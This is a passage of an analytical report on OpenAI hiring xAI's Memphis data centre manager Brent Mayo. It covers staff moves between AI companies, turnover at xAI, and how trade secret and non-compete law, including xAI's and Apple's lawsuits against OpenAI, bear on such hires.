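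Companies are selective about whom they hire. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM inventors, found that the quality of their work and the kind of knowledge they held affected who moved. A rival can judge an inventor's work from published patents, but it is harder for an outsider to see who kept a construction site on schedule. Mayo was xAI's public face in Memphis, so OpenAI may have hired the most visible builder. But Ruddarraju had worked at xAI and could have told OpenAI whose work mattered there.

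There seems to be no comparable study of data centre builders, or of construction managers at AI companies. The existing studies partly support the fifth premise. Mayo's general skill and some of his contacts should move with him, and OpenAI is the kind of company that can learn from a newcomer. For perhaps a year or two, he will probably be less effective than he was in Memphis.

### The moves from Musk's AI business to OpenAI

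Mayo was one of at least seven people who went from Musk's AI business to OpenAI between July 2025 and October 2026. Kyle Kosic had made the same move a year before the first of them.

| Reported | Person | Earlier job | Job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Uday Ruddarraju | Head of infrastructure engineering, xAI | Scaling team, now head of compute and infrastructure |
| July 2025 | Mike Dalton | Infrastructure engineer, xAI | Scaling team |
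| September 2025 | Mike Liberatore | Finance chief, xAI | Business finance officer for AI infrastructure |
| July 2026 | Brent Mayo | Manager of the Memphis sites, xAI | Data centre build and delivery |
| September 2026 | Brian McCarthy | President of global revenue, Cursor | Vice-president of worldwide sales |
| October 2026 | Ismail Elmas | Senior vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Cursor | Vice-president of sales for the same region |
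| October 2026 | Graham Seamans | Head of sales, xAI | Head of cybersecurity sales |

Four of the seven went into infrastructure, each with different experience. Ruddarraju had worked on a 100,000-GPU training run for xAI's Grok 3 model, according to Constantin. Timsina and Rajan (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires former xAI CFO Mike Liberatore as business finance officer* that Liberatore had helped xAI raise $5 billion in debt and another $5 billion in equity. His experience with lenders could matter as much to OpenAI's projects as Mayo's experience on site, since the Georgia campus still needs funding. Mayo is the only one of the four whose known work centred on sites, permits and local officials.

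The sales hires have little to do with building, and two of the three, McCarthy and Elmas, hardly came from xAI. They worked for Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought in August 2026 for $60 billion, according to 界面's *OpenAI一个月内再从SpaceX招募销售高管，加速拓展欧洲等市场* (2026). McCarthy was at SpaceX for about a month. Forlini reported that OpenAI's new revenue chief, Dali Rajic, was McCarthy's boss at the software company AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018, which probably explains McCarthy's move better than anything at xAI does.

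Seamans is a clearer case. He had led xAI's sales team since August 2025 and worked on selling Grok to Wall Street firms, according to 钛媒体. OpenAI hired him on 16 October, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI挖角xAI核心销售负责人* (2026).

xAI has recruited too. In March 2026 it hired two senior leaders from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, who would both report to Musk, as The Information reported. Musk had just said that xAI was "currently behind on coding" and expected it to catch up by the middle of the year. Five months later SpaceX bought the whole of Cursor. It may have wanted Cursor's customers and revenue as well, but the purchase suggests that two leaders were not enough to give xAI what Cursor had.

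Buying a whole company keeps its teams together at first, which should preserve more know-how than hiring one or two people. But employees can still leave, and OpenAI hired two of Cursor's sales leaders within about ten weeks of the purchase.

### Whether it helps to join former colleagues

In the analyst study, the analysts who kept up their performance moved with their teammates. Mayo joined OpenAI a year after his former colleagues Ruddarraju and Dalton, who had worked mainly on the computers while he dealt with sites, power and local officials. The study therefore gives little reason to think that their presence makes his skill more portable. His closest colleagues were probably the people who managed contractors in Memphis, and nobody has reported that any of them came with him.

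Ruddarraju and Dalton are a much better example of a group move. Both had worked at Robinhood before xAI, according to LatestLY. They joined the same team at OpenAI in the same week. In January 2026, OpenAI also hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz together from the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026).

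Having Ruddarraju in charge might still help Mayo become productive sooner, but it can't replace a team of site managers who already trust one another.

Mayo could also add less because OpenAI already employs former xAI staff, and firms learn more from expertise they lack. His most valuable knowledge is therefore probably about permits, temporary power and construction, where OpenAI had the least experience.

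As far as xAI's contracts and the law allow, Mayo could bring much more of his know-how to OpenAI if several of his former site managers joined him, because the group would already know how to work together.

### Competition for data centre staff

The best evidence of fierce competition for staff concerns AI researchers rather than people who can build data centres. In 2025 Meta offered top researchers up to $300 million over four years and made at least ten such offers to OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder (2025). After Meta hired four OpenAI researchers, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote to colleagues that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home", as Quartz reported, and OpenAI began to rework its pay.

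Pay for builders is far lower than the largest Meta offers. OpenAI's March 2026 advertisement for a head of data centre delivery offered at most $495,000 a year, while those Meta offers averaged $75 million a year, about 150 times as much. OpenAI may add shares to the advertised salary, but they are unlikely to close the gap.

The advertisement also can't show whether competition has *increased*, because it gives the pay for one job at one time. Better evidence would be a rise over several years in the pay for the same job, or in the time companies take to fill it. Hess (2026), in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, treats Chris Malone's exit from OpenAI as a sign that the industry struggles to keep talented people even with large pay packages. That may be right, but one departure could equally reflect problems at OpenAI.

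The same few companies keep hiring from one another, which suggests that few people have experience at this scale. Malone spent almost 12 years at Google and nearly five at Meta before OpenAI hired him, Oladimeji reported. Adam Wilson, a data centre design engineer, went from Meta to Tesla to lead the technical work on its Cortex supercomputer, and then to OpenAI to lead data centre design, according to Electrek. Spas Lazarov came from Apple, and three leaders of OpenAI's Stargate programme later left for Meta.

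Demand for people who have built large data centers has almost certainly grown, since OpenAI, xAI and their competitors are all planning far larger sites than they were in 2024. Supply can't grow as quickly because that experience takes years to gain. Competition for these people has therefore probably intensified, though there is much less evidence of this than of competition for researchers.

### Whether xAI pushed people out

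OpenAI's offers may only partly explain why people left, because xAI was already losing many staff before Mayo went. In June 2024, Kosic was apparently the only original employee to have left, according to Fortune (2024). By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company*, 2026). Two of them, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within about a day of each other that February, Ba reportedly amid tension over demands to improve the models.

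About a dozen senior engineers had also left, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation and told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones, which is partly true of most start-ups. But he also said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and apologised to good applicants whom it had turned away. xAI probably had not planned to lose so many people, since it was searching its old rejections for replacements.

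Trouble at Musk's AI group continued after Mayo left. In June 2026 a former engineer sued, claiming that xAI fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In November the group laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

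Nearly all of this turmoil, however, was among the people who make xAI's models, and the people who build its data centres seem to have been doing well. *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that SpaceX now rents data centre capacity to competitors including Anthropic and Google, and gives the chat's new name as "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The Next Web argues that Musk's management style gets extraordinary results from hardware engineers but works less well with researchers, who can easily find other jobs. If so, Mayo worked in the part of the company where people had least reason to leave.

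Mayo may have had his own reasons to leave. In April 2026 xAI stopped work on the water plant he had championed, and the NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines. Either could have made his job less pleasant, but no public evidence links either to his decision.

Money could also have influenced when Mayo left. SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026). It also meant that xAI staff with SpaceX shares could eventually sell them. Employees often wait for a listing before they leave, though they usually give up any unvested shares. Mayo left xAI around this time, but his shareholding is not public.

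The gap between two jobs can help show whether an executive left because of problems at the old company or an offer from the new one. Liberatore quit xAI in July 2025 after three or four months and started at OpenAI in mid-September, so he may well have left before he had an offer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025) also describes his departure as abrupt. Ruddarraju left xAI and joined OpenAI in the same month, which looks more like recruitment. Mayo apparently had little or no gap, so he probably had the OpenAI job in view when he left.

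OpenAI wasn't a stable place to work either. Axios reported that its chief revenue officer, a longtime chief operating officer and Sam Altman's top deputy all left within about a month in the summer of 2026. But OpenAI could offer a builder the chance to run construction at the first campus it was developing itself.

Knowing what the other builders in Memphis did would make it easier to judge whether Mayo left because of conditions at xAI or because OpenAI attracted him. If many of them left for a variety of companies, xAI was probably driving them out. If they stayed, or went only to OpenAI, OpenAI's appeal is the more likely reason. The reason also affects how much more OpenAI can gain. If the builders are unhappy, OpenAI could hire them as a group fairly easily, and moving as a group is how the analysts kept their performance. If they are content, OpenAI would have to offer each of them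 a better job or more money, and xAI could raise their pay to keep them.

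## What the law lets a new employer use

OpenAI may lawfully use Mayo's general skill as a builder, but not xAI's trade secrets, even those he only remembers. A contract with xAI could restrict him further and perhaps keep him from working for a competitor for a time. Any such contract is private, and whether it could be enforced would depend heavily on which state's law applied.

### What counts as a trade secret

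The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. It covers almost any financial, business, technical or engineering information, including plans, designs and methods, whether or not it's written down. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it and couldn't readily find it out by proper means.

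Under the act, misappropriation means wrongly taking or using a secret. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires one that it knows, or has reason to know, was obtained by improper means such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. Using or disclosing a secret without consent also counts if the company knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone with a duty to protect it. OpenAI could therefore be liable for using a secret that a new employee volunteered. But it is allowed to work out the same thing independently, or to take apart a product it has bought to see how it works.

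A worker's general skill falls outside the definition because it isn't a specific piece of information that the employer owns, and other people in the trade usually have it too. Courts also leave it out because an experienced builder could hardly ever change jobs if employers owned everything their staff learned. If Mayo learned in Memphis to tell when a contractor's schedule is unrealistic, he can use that judgment in any job.

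Lessons from failure are harder to classify. If xAI spent months finding out which battery settings made its generators trip, the results could save a competitor the same work, and a court might well protect them. But a general caution about connecting batteries to generators would be ordinary experience.

Much of what xAI did in Memphis is now public. Permit files and the NAACP's lawsuit contain many details about its turbines, and a video tour showed the inside of Colossus. Any competitor can study these without hiring Mayo.

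### Non-compete agreements

Trade secret law limits what people may use in a new job, while a non-compete agreement can keep them from taking the job. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal the next year. Whether an employer can enforce a non-compete therefore still depends on state law.

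California has treated almost all non-competes for employees as void since the nineteenth century. Since January 2024, another statute has made them unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer breaks California law by trying to enforce one, even if the employee signed it and worked in another state.

Moving to California doesn't guarantee an escape from a non-compete, because courts elsewhere may still enforce it. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Boston upheld an order against Michael Hermalyn, an executive who had left the betting company DraftKings for a competitor in California. The order barred him from competing for a year, even in California. The court applied Massachusetts law, as his contract specified.

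Tennessee courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. The employer must have an interest to protect beyond avoiding ordinary competition, such as confidential information or specialised training it gave the employee. Judges also consider the hardship to the employee and the public interest, and they can narrow a clause that goes too far. xAI could probably meet the first requirement with Mayo, who must have known about some of its plans before it announced them.

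Under a Texas statute, courts enforce a non-compete if it is part of another valid agreement and is reasonable in its length, area and range of banned work. The other agreement can be an employer's promise to share confidential information or a grant of stock options. If the clause is too broad, the judge must rewrite it instead of throwing it out.

Any of these laws could matter to Mayo. He worked in Memphis for xAI, which gave its principal place of business as Palo Alto, California, in a complaint against a former engineer (xAI, 2025). SpaceX, xAI's parent, is headquartered in Texas, and OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. Mayo may also spend much of his time in Georgia, which enforces reasonable non-competes against managers.

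The outcome would depend on whether Mayo signed a non-compete, which state's law it names and where he now works, none of which is public. If he signed a one-year clause under Tennessee law, xAI would have a serious argument for enforcing it if he still lives in Memphis, but a much weaker one if he has moved to San Francisco. He apparently started at OpenAI within about three months of leaving xAI, so probably either he had no non-compete or xAI chose not to enforce it.

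Two other common contract terms could still affect Mayo. He very likely signed a confidentiality agreement, since most technology companies require one, and it can cover information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. A non-solicitation clause bars a former employee from recruiting old colleagues. California courts often refuse to enforce these clauses, but courts in other states are more willing. This could matter a good deal if OpenAI wants to hire some of his Memphis team.

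### Inevitable disclosure

An employer without a non-compete can sometimes argue that a former employee couldn't do the new job without using its secrets. Lawyers call this the doctrine of inevitable disclosure. The best-known case adopting it is PepsiCo v. Redmond, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995.

William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and distribution plans before he took a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. The court upheld an order keeping him out of the new job for about five months, because he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans. It also doubted that he had been honest about the move.

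A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in 2002, in Whyte v. Schlage Lock. Whyte sold locks to Home Depot for Schlage and then joined a competitor, Kwikset. The court reasoned that the doctrine would give Schlage a non-compete that Whyte had never agreed to. Federal judges in northern California take the same view. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed in xAI's suit against the company, cites an August 2025 ruling in a case against NVIDIA. The judge in that case refused to assume that disclosure was inevitable, even though an employee had taken a document from his old employer.

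The law in Tennessee and Texas is less settled. But in every state, a judge applying the federal act can't bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret.

Mayo's position resembles Redmond's in one respect, since he may know where xAI planned to build next and what it planned to buy. That knowledge loses value quickly as xAI announces its sites and starts work on them. A court could also protect it with a narrow order, such as one keeping him out of negotiations with a particular supplier for a few months.

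### xAI's suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 24 September 2025, while Mayo still worked for xAI. It accused OpenAI of hiring people who knew its secrets and inducing them to break their promises of confidentiality. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes the complaint as listing, among those secrets, xAI's "operational advantages in launching data centers".

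The complaint focused on three former employees. xAI said two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its source code. The third was a finance executive whom the court papers do not name. According to Courthouse News, xAI claimed he took its "'secret sauce' of rapid data center deployment" to OpenAI.

OpenAI's motion disputes this reading of the phrase, pointing out that the complaint quotes the executive calling xAI's "data center *team*" the secret sauce. The difference matters because a company can own a deployment plan as a trade secret, but competitors may hire the members of its team. If xAI's advantage lay in its people, the law would do little to stop OpenAI from hiring them.

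xAI did not accuse the executive of downloading or disclosing anything, according to the motion. Its case against him rested on his access to confidential information, his new data centre job and a rude refusal to sign a certificate when he left. In its formal answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) denied having targeted him for his knowledge of data centres. It wrote that he first had contact with the company several weeks after leaving xAI, where he had refused to tolerate what he considered unlawful activity. The answer also states that OpenAI makes all new employees agree not to bring in or use a former employer's confidential information.

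xAI filed a longer complaint about two weeks after OpenAI's motion, with more detail about the alleged secrets and more people accused, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. One former employee, already at OpenAI, had allegedly tried and failed to get xAI's information on hiring and "datacenter optimization", as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* recounts. This was the nearest xAI came to a specific allegation about data centre secrets, and by its own account the attempt failed.

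Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) reported that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal trade secrets, or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI.

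xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). This is a real difficulty for any company in xAI's position. The best evidence of what a competitor has used is normally inside the competitor, and the company can't demand it until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

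Lin dismissed the revised suit for good on 15 June 2026. By then it centred on Li, who never worked for OpenAI. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to reveal secrets about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Lin also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That helps OpenAI with Mayo, because his new colleagues will naturally ask him how xAI built so fast.

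xAI has appealed. Its opening brief, from August, argues that Lin set an "impossibly high bar" and gave bad actors a "roadmap" for escaping liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December. In Musk's separate suit over OpenAI's founding mission, OpenAI prevailed at trial in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, according to The Next Web (2026).

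The dismissals were reportedly based on OpenAI's conduct. They did not settle whether any of xAI's methods for building quickly are trade secrets, so xAI could still make that claim in another case with better evidence. An earlier case shows what that evidence might be. According to OpenAI's motion, the same court let the freight company Flexport sue a start-up because Flexport alleged that a former employee kept its secrets and that the start-up used them to launch products at an "incredible" speed. Building quickly in Georgia would not by itself prove anything against OpenAI, but it could support a claim if someone also found xAI's files there.

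### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple's suit, filed on 10 July 2026, is a more serious threat to OpenAI because it makes detailed claims about OpenAI's own conduct. It concerns consumer devices rather than data centres. Apple also sued io Products, the device start-up OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees who now work for OpenAI, Tang Tan and Chang Liu.

According to Fortune (2026), Apple claims OpenAI encouraged job candidates to study confidential material before interviews and to bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists other allegations, including that OpenAI advised departing staff not to name their next employer so they would keep access to Apple's systems longer. In August, Apple said at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, as Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade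 Secrets* reported.

OpenAI and the two former Apple employees deny the allegations. Some of what Apple complains about is also legal. According to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said California allows OpenAI to hire hundreds of Apple's employees, but OpenAI would have a problem if they took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

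Apple's case has already placed more demands on OpenAI than xAI's did. On 13 October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The judge had also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have specialists copy the contents of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

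OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November. It claims that Apple rehired a man who had spent six months at OpenAI and learned its hardware plans, and that Apple's practices "trap" departing staff, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). It says Apple encourages people to work on personal devices and accounts, then makes it hard to separate work and personal material when they leave. Apple denies the claims. Apple's own case against OpenAI should go to trial on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

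The dispute over devices is relevant to a builder because someone who ran construction sites for two years probably has drawings and messages from contractors on a personal phone, without having meant to take anything. OpenAI said in its answer that xAI had staff use personal messaging apps for work and in some cases kept sending information to their devices after they left. With Apple's case pending, OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to check carefully for such material when the company hires from a competitor.

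### Four invented cases

The following four invented cases show how the rules might apply to a construction manager who moves from xAI to OpenAI. Nobody has accused Mayo of anything like them.

**A copied site drawing.** The manager emails himself a drawing of xAI's electrical layout before leaving and shows it to OpenAI's engineers. This is the clearest violation of the four cases. The act expressly covers plans and designs, the manager broke a duty of secrecy by taking the drawing, and the engineers would have reason to know from its title block that it was xAI's. If xAI had already filed the drawing with a public permit application, it would no longer be secret, though the manager might still have broken his contract. A manager who finds an old drawing on his phone should tell a lawyer before doing anything else, because deleting it could look like hiding evidence.

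The manager remembers that xAI paid $1 million per megawatt for turbines under a confidential contract. The supplier now quotes OpenAI $1.2 million per megawatt, and he tells OpenAI's buyer that the supplier will accept $1 million. That information would be worth $40 million on a 200-megawatt order, so the price has value. If it is still current and xAI kept it secret, this is probably misappropriation, even though he never wrote the price down. He could safely say that the quote seems high and suggest getting two more.

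xAI might still struggle to win the case over the turbine price. In July 2026 the federal appeals court that covers California threw out a $40 million trade secret verdict because the jury had wrongly been told that the defendant must prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. So OpenAI would not have to prove that it could have learned the price lawfully from a broker or another buyer. A price from 2025 may also be worth little by 2027.

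The manager could almost certainly lawfully use the phone number of a transformer salesman he dealt with in Memphis. Salesmen want buyers to have their numbers, and OpenAI could get this one from the supplier's switchboard. Copying xAI's whole supplier file would be different, especially if it recorded prices, delivery times and which firms delivered late, because a competitor would need years to compile the same list.

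Suppose the manager persuades OpenAI to order transformers before the design is finished, because they take so long to arrive. This is also lawful. Ordering early is common sense in this industry, and it is the sort of judgment that makes an experienced manager worth hiring. But xAI may have developed an unpublished standard specification that lets it order transformers without knowing the final layout. OpenAI would need to write its own, which its engineers could do.

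OpenAI would gain most from the fourth case, which is also one of the safest. Ordering early could save months on a building, while knowing the turbine price would save money but little time.

### Whether xAI has objected to Mayo's move

Neither xAI nor SpaceX has objected publicly to Mayo's move, and there is no known lawsuit against him. xAI can act fast when it suspects theft. It sued Li about five weeks after he allegedly copied its code, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. About five months have passed since the Journal reported Mayo's hiring, so the silence is mildly reassuring for OpenAI.

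The absence of a lawsuit isn't conclusive. Companies often settle trade secret disputes through private letters between lawyers, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives xAI three years to sue after it discovers, or should have discovered, a misappropriation. xAI may also prefer to wait for the result of its appeal before starting another case.

The sixth premise is therefore largely true. OpenAI may use Mayo's skill at ordering work, judging contractors and planning around late equipment. The law is more likely to slow OpenAI in hiring his old team, because any non-solicitation clause he signed in Tennessee could stop him from recruiting them himself.
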